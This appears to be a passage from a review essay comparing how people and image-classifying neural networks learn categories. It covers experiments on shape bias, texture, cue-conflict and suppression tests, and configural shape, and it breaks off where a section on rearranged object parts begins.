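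In the unequal version, only about 48 of the 60 images would show the shape. If the model leaves the scattered images out of its count for shape, the weight of A falls to 49 and its probability to 49/113, or about 0.43. A learner without preferences should therefore learn both features in either version, and lean only slightly towards the second when shape is sometimes missing.

The simulations by Malhotra and colleagues gave this result in three of the four experiments. The exception was the single-patch experiment, where the simulated choices followed the second feature when the two features conflicted, even in the equal version. In those images, the white background where other categories' patches would have been was further evidence for the category.

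### People stayed with shape

People did not behave like this model. In the experiments with the single patch, the coloured segment and the patch size, they did about as well on Conflict and Shape items as on Both items. On Non-shape items they averaged between 20% and 24%, no better than guessing, so they had learned the shapes but nothing measurable about the other feature. Even in the unequal versions, where the other feature predicted the category better than shape did, they averaged between 18% and 24% on Non-shape items.

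The results were different for the colour of the whole figure. People's average scores suggested that they used both shape and colour, but Malhotra and colleagues found two groups when they looked at individuals. In the equal version, 12 people relied mainly on shape and 13 on colour. In the unequal version, 7 relied mainly on shape and 18 on colour. We would expect a shift in this direction if people responded to how well each feature predicted the category, but with 25 people in each version, it could easily be chance. Nobody in either group switched from one feature to the other during training.

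The network departed from the ideal model in the opposite direction. In the equal versions, it learned something about shape in three of the four experiments but relied more on the second feature. Its accuracy was high on Non-shape items and at or below chance on Conflict items. In the unequal versions, it relied almost entirely on the second feature, although the change should barely have affected an unbiased learner. Its accuracy on Shape items was then close to chance in most experiments. Two older convolutional networks, AlexNet and VGG-16, showed the same pattern, as did a network without any earlier training.

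People and the network both mostly settled on one feature when two were available. They differed in which feature they chose and in whether a better alternative could change that choice. In the unequal versions, people rather than the network relied on a proxy, because they stayed with the less reliable feature.

### A network trained to prefer shape

One explanation is that people have a lifetime of experience in which shape is useful, while training on ImageNet leads networks to rely on other features. Earlier work had shown that networks can learn a shape bias for familiar objects from suitable training images. Malhotra and colleagues therefore repeated their experiments with a ResNet-50 trained on a style-transferred version of ImageNet, which was made to encourage a shape bias.

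They trained this network on the new categories in two ways. In one, training could adjust all its connections, but only slowly. In the other, they froze 49 of its 50 layers and trained only the last. That layer calculates weighted sums of the activity it receives, so the frozen network could only give new weights to the features it already had. Its accuracy on the training images levelled off at a little over 70%.

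The earlier training improved the network's classification of Shape items when the two features were equally predictive. In some cases the network resembled the ideal model, which can use either feature alone. It still did not resemble people, who could not use the second feature in three of the four experiments. When the second feature was more predictive, the network again relied on it, even with the 49 layers frozen.

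The shape bias disappeared even in the frozen network, whose earlier layers could not change, so overwriting in those layers cannot be the only reason for its loss. The earlier layers evidently still carried enough information about patches, segments, sizes and colours for the last layer to use. The original training had made the network rely on shape for one set of categories without removing the other features from its internal states, and nothing made the new last layer keep favouring shape. A network can therefore have a shape bias on old categories without having one on new categories.

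Experience may still contribute to people's preference for shape. Malhotra and colleagues cite studies in which intensive teaching of new categories produced a shape bias in very young children. A person learns thousands of categories one after another and may also learn which features tend to be worth looking for. Training a network once on ImageNet, whatever the style of the images, reproduces that experience poorly.

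### Features that people could not learn

People may have ignored the second feature because they preferred shape, or because they could not have learned it anyway. To find out which, Malhotra and colleagues removed shape by scattering the segments in every training image, so that the second feature was the only guide to the category. They trained four new groups of ten people, each group with one feature.

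| Feature | What people used when shape was also available | People's accuracy when shape was absent | Network when shape was absent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour and place of one patch | Shape | 17.5% | Learned it |
| Colour of one segment | Shape | 21.5% | Learned it |
| Average patch size | Shape | 52.4% | Learned it |
| Colour of the whole figure | Some used shape, others colour | 98.7% | Learned it |

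People could learn something about patch size when they had to, so they ignored it in the first experiments because they preferred shape. They could not learn the single patch or the coloured segment even when no other feature competed with them. Their failure to use these two features in the first experiments can therefore be explained without a shape bias, although one may have contributed.

In a further experiment, Malhotra and colleagues told participants which feature mattered, showed them examples, tripled the viewing time to three seconds and offered more money. The results did not differ significantly from those without this help. In a pilot study, people could remember the position of a highlighted patch and click on it in a second image, with a typical error of a quarter of a patch's width, so eyesight was not the problem. The difficulty seems to be learning which value of the feature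 belongs to which category. For the coloured segment, a person might have to remember five colours from each image and compare them with the colours in earlier images.

The comparison was uneven because the network trained repeatedly on 2,000 images until it stopped improving, while people in the main experiments had 300 trials. Malhotra and colleagues accept that they did not control every difference, and that with much more training some people might have switched to patch size. But the amount of training is unlikely to explain the network's choice, because the network favoured the more predictive feature from the start. Showing people the images for only 100 milliseconds did not make them more like the network. Their accuracy on Both items fell to just under 60%, but they still used shape.

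### Children and a network with few labels

Qiu and Leong tested younger learners with far fewer examples. Size, shape or surface pattern defined each of their six categories, which had names such as "modi" and "zorg". Each child saw six pairs of objects per category, and an experimenter named the objects in one, three or all six pairs. For example, she said that both objects in a same-category pair were modis, or that only one object in a mixed pair was.

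The pairs also differed in alignment, which is how easily a learner can match two objects part by part and see what they have in common. In high-alignment pairs, a modi and a non-modi differed only in the defining feature, while two modis shared that feature but had different colours, which made colour easy to rule out. In low-alignment pairs, a modi and a non-modi differed in several ways, while two modis shared both the defining feature and their colour, so a child could mistake colour for what made them modis.

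The network, an 18-layer model from the same family as ResNet-50, processed the two objects in each pair separately. People and the network then judged new objects. The table gives their mean proportion correct after one, three and six labelled pairs.

| Defining feature | Alignment | Children: 1, 3, 6 labels | Network: 1, 3, 6 labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size | High | 0.69, 0.88, 1.00 | 0.91, 0.90, 0.90 |
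| Size | Low | 0.56, 0.62, 0.48 | 1.00, 1.00, 1.00 |
| Shape | High | 1.00, 0.96, 0.96 | 0.53, 0.69, 0.80 |
| Shape | Low | 0.79, 0.94, 0.90 | 0.60, 0.53, 0.60 |
| Pattern | High | 1.00, 0.94, 1.00 | 0.68, 0.87, 0.90 |
| Pattern | Low | 0.81, 0.73, 0.82 | 0.72, 0.98, 0.93 |

Size was the hardest feature for children and the easiest for the network. With one labelled pair and high alignment, children learned a shape category perfectly while the network was close to guessing. With size, low alignment and six labelled pairs, it was the other way round, so which one appears to learn better depends on the conditions tested.

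Low alignment reduced children's accuracy by about 20 percentage points overall. The loss was clear for size and pattern, but smaller and not statistically reliable for shape. Low alignment had no reliable overall effect on the network, but more labels helped it with shape only when alignment was high. Going from one labelled pair to six raised its accuracy on shape from 0.53 to 0.80 when alignment was high, and left it at 0.60 when alignment was low. Extra labels had no reliable overall effect on children, although their scores for size rose steadily when alignment was high.

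The kind of label may have mattered more to children than the number of labels. In an exploratory analysis of the condition with three labelled pairs, children did better when more of the labels marked both objects as members of the category. With one labelled pair, the results tended weakly in the opposite direction.

These figures should be treated with some caution. The 24 children provided 144 category scores, an average of eight for each of the 18 combinations in the table. The scoring may also have favoured the children. Qiu and Leong describe the children's score as the number of category members, out of six, that they correctly identified. By that measure, a child who picked all 12 test pictures would have had a perfect score, whereas the network's accuracy counted every image. This difference in scoring could explain why children did much better on shape than on size only if they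 were more inclined to pick everything when shape was the defining feature.

Unlike the experiments with coloured patches, this one had no items on which features conflicted. It measured which features each learner could pick up from a few examples, which is closer to availability than to preference. Size may simply be more available to a network than shape. Still, across the two experiments, networks had no trouble with size or with local features that people found difficult, and people had the advantage on shape.

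### Rules that need one feature and rules that need two

Learners can also differ in how hard they find it to combine features. Psychologists distinguish filtration rules, which depend on only one feature, from condensation rules, which require the learner to combine features. People learn filtration rules faster, presumably because they can concentrate on the one feature that matters. In earlier work by John Kruschke, a simple neural network learned both kinds of rule equally fast, and many researchers took this as evidence that such networks could not model human attention.

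In *Attentional Bias in Human Category Learning*, Hanson, Caglar and Hanson (2018) asked whether a deeper network would learn more like people. They first used Kruschke's eight rectangles, which varied in height and in the position of a line inside them. A filtration rule divided the rectangles by height alone or by line position alone. The condensation rule cut diagonally across the two features, so neither was enough on its own. Twenty people each learned one of the two kinds of rule, and those with a filtration rule learned faster.

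The networks received the rectangles through eight input units, one for each of the four heights and four line positions, rather than as pictures. The shallow network had a single layer of units between its input and output, and like Kruschke's network, it learned both rules at the same rate. The deeper network had an additional layer of three units. It learned the filtration rule faster, as people did, although it had no built-in mechanism for attention.

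The deeper network resembled people only in the order of difficulty. It needed 2,000 rounds of training where the shallow one needed 50, and its accuracy stayed near chance for a long time before it rose, whereas people improved from the beginning. Hanson and colleagues attribute part of the slowness to the network's small number of units, which they chose to match Kruschke's network.

Hanson and colleagues then repeated the comparison with 20 computer-generated faces, which the networks received as greyscale images of 50 × 50 pixels. Even a shallow network learned the filtration categories faster, so a network can produce the human pattern without depth. They suggest that richer input, or the larger network it requires, may have a similar effect to depth.

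However, the faces are weaker evidence about attention than the rectangles. In the filtration task, each category consisted of ten faces generated from a single prototype, while in the condensation task, each category mixed faces from both prototypes. The average correlation between faces in the same category was 0.89 in the filtration task and 0.65 in the condensation task, and faces from different categories were also less alike in the filtration task. Almost any learner that relies on overall similarity would therefore learn the filtration categories more easily, even without attending to a few features and ignoring the others.

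The results with rectangles show that a conclusion about one network may not apply to another with an extra layer. But they don't establish which features the deeper network would use when features indicate different categories, because a network can learn two rules in the same order as people without favoring the same features.

### Learning from the training pictures before learning the category

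In all these experiments, one or two stated features determined the category. In *Comparing supervised learning dynamics*, Huber, Mast and Wichmann (2024) made looser categories, whose members resemble one another in overlapping ways, as in many everyday categories. A program that imitates the growth and evolution of living things produced three "parent" objects and then a hundred descendants of each. Each parent's descendants formed one category, and the three categories were named the Lauz, the Puns and the Eulf.

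People and networks learned from the same 36 images, which showed six objects per category from two angles. They went through the images six times, and after each pass they classified 51 new images without feedback. The new images showed training objects from unfamiliar angles and objects the learner had never seen. People saw each image for 300 milliseconds, followed by visual noise. Six network designs, already trained on ImageNet, went through the same procedure 20 times each. Three were older convolutional networks and three were newer designs, including a vision transformer.

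By the end, people correctly classified 79% of the training images and 75% of the new ones, compared with 33% expected by chance. At their best, the older networks averaged 92% on training images but 75% on new ones, and the recent networks averaged 96% and 83%. Huber and colleagues conclude that networks need no more new examples than people do. This applies only to networks that are already pretrained, because the count of 36 examples excludes the million or so ImageNet photographs used in pretraining.

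The main difference was in the course of learning. Huber and colleagues define the generalisation lag as

ΔG = (1/|E|) × Σ (training accuracy − test accuracy),

where the sum runs over the set E of passes in which the learner was already above chance on the training images and its accuracy on new images had not started to fall. People had a lag of 0.002. Among the networks it ranged from 0.048 for ConvNeXt, one of the recent convolutional designs, to about 0.25 for EfficientNet, with 0.232 for ResNet-50. A network's accuracy on ImageNet did not predict its lag, and neither did its size.

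Huber and colleagues interpret this as two-stage learning, in which networks first learn things specific to the training images and only later learn features that apply to new images, while people learn those general features from the start. The results also fit a simpler explanation, which is that the network memorised some of the training images. A network can easily memorise 36 pictures, but a person who sees each for 300 milliseconds cannot. Memorised answers would raise the network's training accuracy above its test accuracy even if it used the same features as people for everything else.

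Huber and colleagues tested 12 people and included 7 in the analysis. They excluded one who was above chance at the start and others who did not clearly improve, so the human results describe successful learners. ConvNeXt's lag was much closer to people's than to EfficientNet's, so it is hard to treat the lag as a fixed property of networks. The experiment used one set of objects and had no cue-conflict test, so we cannot tell from it which features caused the difference.

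### Closer agreement on photographs and rendered objects

In *Evaluating alignment between humans and neural network representations in image-based learning tasks*, Demircan, Saanum and colleagues (2023) used photographs of animals and objects from a public collection called THINGS. In each of 120 trials, participants saw a photograph and decided which of two dinosaurs would like the thing shown as a gift. They had to learn from feedback that the dinosaurs' tastes depended on how metallic the thing was or, for other groups, on how strongly it was associated with food or animals. The 91 people in the analysis did better than chance within a few trials, even though no photograph appeared twice.

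Demircan and colleagues then gave the same task to 86 pretrained models. They kept each model's connections fixed and recorded the activity each photograph produced in one of the model's last layers. For language models, they used the object's name instead of the photograph. Before each trial, they trained a simple classifier on the photographs the participant had already seen and their correct categories, then used it to predict the category of the next photograph. Most models could do the task, and the best were as accurate as people.

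The next step was to see how well a model's predictions matched what each participant chose, right or wrong. Demircan and colleagues measured this with

R² = 1 − L_model / L_random,

where L measures how badly the predictions fit the choices, and a model that guesses has an R² of 0. All but one of the 86 models predicted people's choices better than chance. Versions of CLIP took the first seven places. In a second task, 82 people learned which of two photographs would earn more points, and versions of CLIP again gave the best predictions.

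Two accurate learners will agree fairly often even if they have nothing else in common. If each is right 75% of the time in a two-category task and their errors are independent, they will make the same choice on 62.5% of trials. Shared accuracy can't fully explain CLIP's agreement with people, though, because 16 models, 14 of them versions of CLIP, predicted people's category choices better than the features that Demircan and colleagues had used to define the categories. Those models must have captured something about people's mistakes.

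The photographs showed familiar things, but Lee and DiCarlo (2023), in *How well do rudimentary plasticity rules predict adult visual object learning?*, found close agreement for unfamiliar objects as well. People learned to tell apart 64 pairs of computer-generated 3D objects, which appeared at random positions, sizes and angles on random backgrounds. They chose correctly 65% of the time after one example and 87% by the hundredth trial.

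Lee and DiCarlo compared these learning curves with those of 2,408 models. Each model fed the fixed output of one layer of an ImageNet-trained network into a final decision stage, which one of seven simple rules adjusted after feedback. The best models used the later layers of deep networks. Their curves came surprisingly close to the human ones, and they did worse on many of the pairs that people found difficult. No model accounted for all the consistent patterns in people's behaviour. According to Huber and colleagues, these models also generalised less well than people from one or a few examples.

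### Which differences in design explain the disagreement

One difference is that Demircan and colleagues and Lee and DiCarlo kept the networks' features fixed and trained only a simple final stage. This gives a network less freedom to find features that people would never use than if it could change all its connections, but it cannot be enough to make the network choose as people do. Malhotra and colleagues trained their frozen network in the same way, and it still followed the more predictive feature where people followed shape.

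The objects in Lee and DiCarlo's experiment were also artificial, so artificial material is not a sufficient explanation either. They differed from the coloured figures in that their shape was the useful information. Backgrounds, positions and sizes varied at random, so a network had no easier feature to use. The photographs likewise offered no deliberately planted alternative to metal, food or animals. Malhotra and colleagues, by contrast, gave learners two features that were each enough to identify the category, and then separated them. Networks can use the same feature as people when it is the best one available, but still abandon it for another that predicts the category better.

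The features also differed in how easily people could find them. Demircan and colleagues used the three most prominent features from a model of how people judge the similarity of objects, so people were almost certain to find them easily. The position of a single patch among dozens, by contrast, is very hard to find. The experiments without shape support this explanation, because the same kind of participants who could not learn the patch reached nearly 99% when the colour of the whole figure indicated the category. People and the network also agreed very closely on that feature.

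The choice of model probably affected how closely the models agreed with people. Malhotra and colleagues used convolutional networks trained only on images, while CLIP made the best predictions in the experiment with photographs. CLIP was also the closest to people in Burgert and colleagues' suppression tests with familiar objects, and the standard ResNet-50 was further away. Demircan and colleagues found that training with captions improved predictions even among models of the same size trained on the same collection of images, though captions add information that the pictures lack. But since nearly all 86 models predicted people's choices to some degree, the type of model explains differences in the strength of the agreement better than why there was agreement at all.

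An R² above 0 means that a model's predictions carry some information about people's choices, but the model and the people may use different cues. Metallic things are often shiny, grey and made by people, so a learner could do well using any of these properties. To find out which one a learner uses, an experimenter would need photographs of shiny things that are not metal, or of metal things covered in thick paint.

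The most informative next experiment would combine the two designs. People and CLIP would learn to sort photographs in which every metallic object also had a small coloured mark at a fixed place, and would then be tested on food and animals with the same mark. The results with the coloured figures suggest that people would overlook the mark. If CLIP sorted by the mark, that would show that its agreement with people on photographs depends on the absence of such marks. If CLIP ignored it, the preference for the most predictive feature would look more like a property of the networks Malhotra and colleagues tested than of neural networks in general.

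## Shape and texture when they disagree

For familiar objects such as cats and clocks, researchers have argued most about whether people and networks rely on shape or surface texture. Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, argued that convolutional networks rely more on texture than on overall shape, contrary to the once common view that they combine edges into parts and parts into whole shapes. Their main evidence came from images that had the shape of one category and the texture of another.

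### Making a cue-conflict image

To make a cat with elephant skin, style transfer starts from two pictures: a photograph of a cat on a white background and a close-up of an elephant's skin. A program passes both through a trained network. For the cat, it records how strongly the network's filters respond at each position, which preserves the layout of the picture. For the skin, it records only how the responses of each pair of filters go together over the whole picture:

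G_ij = Σ_p F_i(p) × F_j(p),

where F_i(p) is the response of filter i at position p. Because the sum runs over all positions, G contains information about which patterns occur together but not about where they are, and this serves as a working definition of texture. The program then adjusts the pixels of a new picture until its layout matches the cat's and its G matches the elephant's.

Geirhos and colleagues used 160 photographs of objects and 48 of textures. Some categories have no obvious texture, so for bottles they used pictures of many bottles side by side. They kept only pictures that all four of their networks classified correctly, so if a network later failed to follow a cue, it was not because it couldn't recognise the original picture. They then made five images for each of the 256 pairings of a shape category with a texture category. The two categories matched in 80 of these 1,280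 images and conflicted in the other 1,200.

### What the score leaves out

Shape bias is the number of shape answers divided by the total number of shape and texture answers, so it ignores answers that match neither cue, even when these are the majority. Kim and colleagues reported that when convolutional networks trained on ImageNet could choose among all 1,000 classes, they named the shape in an average of 4% of cue-conflict images and the texture in 21%. On 1,200 images, a network with these accuracies would give 48 shape answers, 252 texture answers and 900 answers that match neither cue. Its shape bias would be 48/300, or 0.16, regardless of what those 900 answers were.

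The usual scoring allows only a few preselected classes, which raises the average accuracies to 20% for shape and 30% for texture. That would mean 240 shape answers, 360 texture answers and a shape bias of 0.40, more than double the previous score for the same network and images.

Shape bias can also rise while a network gets worse at recognising shapes. Kim and colleagues reduced the precision of the numbers inside several ResNets in steps from 32 bits to 2. The networks became less accurate on ordinary photographs, but their preference for shape on the cue-conflict images increased. Kim and colleagues also tested shape and texture in separate images and found that the networks had become less sensitive to both.

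### The original result

Geirhos and colleagues first tried simpler images. Networks recognised black silhouettes and line drawings much less well than people did, but the networks had never trained on such images, so the unfamiliar format could have been the reason. Images made with style transfer are closer to photographs. Ten people viewed the cue-conflict images and clicked on the category they saw, after the researchers told them there was no right or wrong answer. The table gives the shares of shape and texture decisions, leaving out answers that matched neither cue.

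| Learner | Followed shape | Followed texture |
|---|---|---|
| People | 95.9% | 4.1% |
| AlexNet | 42.9% | 57.1% |
| GoogLeNet | 31.2% | 68.8% |
| ResNet-50 | 22.1% | 77.9% |
| VGG-16 | 17.2% | 82.8% |

A larger ResNet trained on Open Images, another big collection of photographs, also preferred texture, so the preference was not peculiar to ImageNet. The network's design did not make it inevitable either, since a ResNet-50 trained on stylised photographs had a shape bias of 81%.

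To test whether people could use texture instead, Geirhos and colleagues told ten more participants to ignore the shapes and name the textures. Geirhos and colleagues inferred that people find it extremely difficult to ignore shape, because these participants still showed a substantial shape bias.

Later work suggests that people answered by shape partly because the textures were hard to recognize. Kim and colleagues asked 22 people to name both the shape and the texture in these cue-conflict images. The participants named 78% of the shapes correctly but only 42% of the textures. A person who can't make out a texture has little choice but to answer by shape, whatever the instructions.

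The images may have favoured texture for networks. Burgert and colleagues point out that style transfer spreads the texture over the background as well as the object, so the texture fills more of the image than the shape does. The transferred texture also carries colours and pieces of contour from its source, so an answer counted as a texture decision could rest on, for example, a fragment of a clock's outline. These flaws and the silhouette icons on the response screen would have widened the gap between people and networks.

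In one control experiment, Geirhos and colleagues filled the silhouette of one object with the texture of another instead of using style transfer. The 32 participants again followed shape, but the networks' texture bias was weaker. This was an early sign that the size of the bias depends on how the images are made.

### Cleaner images and newer networks

Kim and colleagues presented shape and texture in separate images. They drew the contours of an object in white on black for the shape images, and rearranged patches cut from inside an object for the texture images. They chose ten categories with distinctive shapes, such as hourglasses, and ten with distinctive textures, such as strawberries. People named 99% of the shapes and 87% of the textures correctly.

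A network's score on each image is one divided by the rank of the correct answer among all its possible answers, so a correct first choice scores 1 and a correct second choice scores ½. Its average score on the shape images is its shape sensitivity, S, and its average score on the texture images is its texture sensitivity, T. The preference for texture is T/(S + T). For a standard ResNet-50 this was 0.49, whereas the cue-conflict images had given 0.77.

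However, shape and texture never conflict in these images. A network that scores 0.49 recognises isolated shapes and isolated textures about equally well, but it might still classify by texture whenever both are present. The score is closer to a comparison of two single-feature tests than to a preference, as Kim and colleagues call it.

They also tested newer models by adding a simple classifier to each model's fixed features. Only one of three models of OpenCLIP, an open version of CLIP, showed a statistically significant preference for shape on the standard cue-conflict images, but all three did on the separate images. Three versions of DINOv2, a vision transformer trained on photographs without labels or captions, showed this preference on both sets.

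*Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (2026) also found that, on a cue-conflict version of TinyImageNet, a smaller dataset based on ImageNet, standard image networks mostly followed texture, while networks trained with guidance from language relied markedly more on shape. The evidence that captions or other language supervision bring networks closer to people is therefore fairly consistent in direction, but the OpenCLIP result shows that tests on a given set of images may miss the change.

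### Removing one cue at a time

Burgert and colleagues dispute the claim that convolutional networks are biased towards texture. They ran their suppression tests on 800 photographs, 50 from each of 16 everyday categories. Each photograph had five versions: the original, two with shuffled tiles, one with smoothed surfaces and one in grey. Twenty participants each saw every photograph once, in one of its versions. The networks classified all the versions, and their answers counted as correct only if they gave the right category a probability above 0.5.

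The table shows how much accuracy each learner lost, as a percentage of its original accuracy. The 3 × 3 grid tests global shape, and the 6 × 6 grid tests local shape.

| Learner | Global shape | Local shape | Texture | Colour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 3.5% | 23.7% | 2.1% | 0.1% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 16.8% | 72.4% | 20.5% | 7.6% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 5.7% | 38.2% | 13.3% | 5.2% |
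| EfficientNet | 13.0% | 76.0% | 10.8% | 1.3% |
| ConvNeXtV2 | 5.1% | 35.3% | 7.5% | 3.1% |
| Vision transformer (ViT) | 7.0% | 36.4% | 7.9% | 2.3% |
| Swin transformer | 7.6% | 28.7% | 9.4% | 5.9% |
| CLIP | 4.1% | 24.2% | 5.1% | 1.6% |

Every learner lost the most when the small tiles broke up local shape. Burgert and colleagues conclude that convolutional networks have no inherent texture bias and depend mainly on local shape. Modern training nearly halved that dependence in ResNet-50 without changing its design, but EfficientNet, which also had a modern training recipe, still lost 76%. CLIP came closest to people on global shape, local shape and texture, while EfficientNet was slightly closer on colour.

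The table still shows a large difference between people and networks in their use of texture. With smoothing, the standard ResNet-50 lost about ten times as much of its accuracy as people did. It also lost more from smoothing than from the 3 × 3 shuffle. "Not biased towards texture" describes how cues rank within a network, so a network that fits this description can still depend on texture more than people do.

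Even the ranking of features within a network is uncertain, because the alterations were not equally strong. By Burgert and colleagues' own measures, smoothing left about half of the texture, while the 6 × 6 shuffle left about 18% of the shape. Stronger smoothing might have hurt the networks' performance more. Comparisons between people and networks on the same alteration are safer, because both were tested with the same degradation.

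The shuffle also added borders between the tiles. To measure their effect, Burgert and colleagues copied the borders onto unshuffled photographs. With an 8 × 8 grid, the standard ResNet-50 kept 54% of its original accuracy when only the borders were added and 7% when the tiles were shuffled. ConvNeXtV2 kept 91% and 35%. The borders therefore explain part of the standard network's drop in accuracy, but not most of it.

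The rule for counting a network's answer also affected the results. People chose a category or pressed a "not clear" button. If a network's most probable category counts as its answer, however low the probability, the standard ResNet-50 loses 64% of its accuracy on local shape instead of 72%. Under the same rule, ConvNeXtV2 loses 25%, very close to the 24% that people lost. At least one convolutional network therefore matches people on the cue where the standard ResNet-50 differs from them most.

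Kim and colleagues tried the suppression method on ResNet-50s trained with images that force the network to answer by shape. The results did not show the shift towards shape that they expected. This counts against the method only if the training did make the networks depend more on shape, which is what a test of this kind is supposed to measure.

### What twenty participants can establish

Each group of five participants covered all five versions of the photographs, so the twenty participants provided four complete sets of answers. Burgert and colleagues' significance test uses four values for people and four for the standard ResNet-50. All four comparisons were significant. The difference for local shape was 49 percentage points, which is very unlikely to be due to chance.

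The sample is much too small for finer conclusions. CLIP's loss on local shape was within one percentage point of people's, but another twenty participants could easily move the human average by more than that. Averages over four sets of answers also show little about how individuals differ. In the experiments with coloured figures, some people sorted by shape and others by colour, so the group average described neither. The same could happen here and go unnoticed.

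Burgert and colleagues report effect sizes between 8.7 and 39.8, much larger than the values around 1 that are common in psychology. Each effect size is a difference divided by its variation across the four pairs of values. That variation is small because each value is presumably an average over many photographs. An effect size of 39.8 therefore does not mean that people differ from networks by nearly 40 times the normal variation between people.

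The choice of photographs also limits what the result shows. People recognised 97% of the originals, and most of the pictures were easy for a ResNet-50. A person may use texture in pictures like these and still manage without it, because the outline is enough to identify the object. The 2% loss shows that people rarely need texture to tell a cat from a clock, but it is weak evidence about harder decisions, such as telling two breeds of dog apart.

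### Adding shading to the outline

A silhouette filled with a new texture has no shading, so a learner must recognise the object from its outline alone. In *Three-dimensional shape cues affect human and artificial recognition systems differently* (PLOS ONE, May 2026), Cutler, Baumel and colleagues asked whether the missing shading had made networks look more dependent on texture than they are.

They rendered 100 computer models of objects, from elephants to mailboxes, from 12 directions. The models were white, so brightness varied only because of shading and the shadows that one part of an object cast on another. To make a "3D" image, they multiplied the brightness of each pixel by a texture, which left the shading visible. To make a "2D" image, they filled the flat silhouette with the same texture. With 100 textures, this gave 120,000 images of each kind. The background was always black,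 so the texture never covered a larger area than the object.

Cutler and colleagues tested five networks: three ResNet-50s trained in different ways, a vision transformer (ViT) and a Swin transformer. They also tested 125 students, who named the shapes in one block of trials and the textures in another. Both had ten categories to choose from.

| Learner and image | Shape correct | Texture correct |
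|---|---|---|
| People, outline only | 87% | 56% |
| People, with 3D cues | 92% | about 58% |
| Networks, outline only | 35% | 27% |
| Networks, with 3D cues | 46% | 19% |

The 3D cues raised the networks' accuracy on shape by 11 percentage points and people's by about 5. People had less room to improve, since they already recognised most objects from the outline. The networks' average shape bias rose from 56% to 70%. Every network except Swin gave more shape answers than texture answers even without shading, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that current networks rely mainly on texture.

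Cutler and colleagues acknowledge that people and networks did different tasks, but argue that this can't explain why people recognized shape better. A network gave one answer to each image, which could match the shape, the texture or neither, while people knew in advance which cue to name. Even if every texture answer from the networks counted as a correct shape answer, the networks' accuracy on the outline images would be about 61%, compared with 87% for people.

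This argument works for the ability to recognise shapes, but the experiment did not measure which cue people prefer. Putting people's accuracies into the formula for shape bias would give 87/(87 + 56), or 0.61, barely above the networks' 0.56. But in the experiment by Geirhos and colleagues, people given neutral instructions followed shape in 96% of their shape-or-texture decisions. The 0.61 is so much lower because people can name many textures when asked.

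Shading seems to help people and networks in different ways. In a second experiment, people recognised objects from familiar angles with 95% accuracy whether or not the objects were shaded. From unusual angles, such as from behind, shading raised their accuracy from 85% to 94%. It raised the networks' accuracy by 12 points at familiar angles and 8 points at unusual ones. Cutler and colleagues infer that people use shading to work out an object's three-dimensional structure, while networks treat it as another surface pattern that resembles their training photographs. The inference about people is less secure at familiar angles, because their 95% accuracy without shading left little room for improvement.

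Retraining only the last layer of the ViT raised its accuracy on the shaded shapes from 62% to about 98%. The earlier layers therefore already carried most of the necessary information about shape, but the network gave it too little weight. The test used the same 100 objects as the retraining, though, so it doesn't show that the network could do as well with new ones.

### Texture matters more for finer distinctions

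Cutler and colleagues suggest that networks may use texture more than people do partly because the networks learn to distinguish more similar categories. ImageNet's 1,000 classes include silky terriers and soft-coated wheaten terriers, whereas the participants only had to distinguish categories as different as bears and bathtubs. People also use texture more when they distinguish similar categories.

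Results from Burgert and colleagues fit this suggestion. After smoothing, the standard ResNet-50 kept about 80% of its accuracy on the 16 broad categories, but a ResNet-50 kept an average of only 62% across all 1,000 ImageNet classes. The broad-category photographs were also easier, so the finer classes may not explain the whole difference. Local shape still mattered more than texture for 88% of the 1,000 classes. The classes that depended unusually little on local shape included zebras, corn, stone walls and guacamole.

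The features a network relies on also depend on the subject of the images. Burgert and colleagues repeated the suppression tests with ResNet-50s trained on medical images and on aerial and satellite images. The medical networks were more sensitive to a loss of colour, particularly for tissue and skin, while the aerial and satellite networks were more sensitive to a loss of texture. Relying on texture is reasonable for fields and residential areas, which have characteristic patterns but no typical outline.

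### Preference and dependence

Suppose a learner gives three points to the category that matches the texture and two to the category that matches the shape, and needs only one point to recognise an object. In a conflict it always follows texture, so its shape bias is 0. Without texture, the two points for shape are still enough, so it loses no accuracy. Another learner gives two points for shape and one for texture, but needs all three to recognise an object. When a conflict forces it to choose, it always follows shape, so its shape bias is 1, but it fails on every picture without texture.

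Cue-conflict tests measure which feature a person or network prefers, while suppression tests measure how much their accuracy depends on each feature. The two measures can differ in real networks too. Swin gave the most texture answers of the five networks in the conflict images of Cutler and colleagues, but smoothing reduced its accuracy less than that of either ResNet-50 in the tests by Burgert and colleagues. CLIP had nearly the same dependences as people, but the related OpenCLIP models showed no clear preference for shape in the standard conflict images. The studies used different versions of these models, so the contrast is only suggestive.

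Both methods support two claims. For everyday categories, people strongly prefer shape to texture and usually don't need fine texture. A standard ResNet-50 is affected by texture much more than people are, both when texture conflicts with shape and when texture is degraded.

A standard ResNet-50 had a shape bias of 22% with style transfer, 56% with filled silhouettes and 69% with shaded objects. In suppression tests, it lost far more accuracy without local shape than without texture. The claim that convolutional networks rely mainly on texture therefore does not hold up. Only the suppression tests support the opposite claim, that such networks rely mainly on local shape, and those tests altered shape much more strongly than texture.

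A high shape bias also doesn't show what kind of shape information a learner uses. In *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models*, Doshi, Konkle and colleagues (2025) tested 86 networks and found that shape bias accounted for only about 41% of the variation in scores on a test of configural shape, the arrangement of an object's parts into a whole. A network could get many of its shape answers from individual features, such as a pointed ear or the curve of a tail.

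## Overall form and local detail

Configural shape changes when the parts of an object stay the same but move to different places. If the ears in a picture of a rabbit were moved from its head to under its belly, a learner that uses configural shape would hesitate or give another answer, while a learner that looks only for long ears would still answer "rabbit". Shape bias doesn't distinguish these two learners. In a cue-conflict image with the shape of a rabbit and the texture of a clock, the ears are where they belong, so both learners answer "rabbit" and both count as following shape.

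A network can have a fairly high shape bias without having learned anything. *Quantifying the Quality of Shape and Texture Representations in Deep Neural Network* gives the example of an AlexNet with random connections. It named the shape in only 5.75% of the images, but it named the texture about as rarely, so its shape bias was 0.466. The paper proposes multiplying the shape bias by the accuracy on shape and taking the square root, which gives this network √(0.466 × 0.0575), or 0.164. Among more than 100 trained networks, none named the shape in more than 52.5% of the images, and higher shape biases came at least as much from weaker use of texture as from better recognition of shape. Recognising a rabbit by its ears still counts as a success in the corrected score, so experimenters have to move the parts of an object to find out whether a learner uses its overall form.

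### Rearranged parts and jagged edges

The argument that networks do not use configural shape goes back to Baker, Lu and colleagues (2018), in *Deep convolutional networks do not classify based on global object shape*. They tested AlexNet and the 19-layer VGG-19, two convolutional networks trained on ImageNet.

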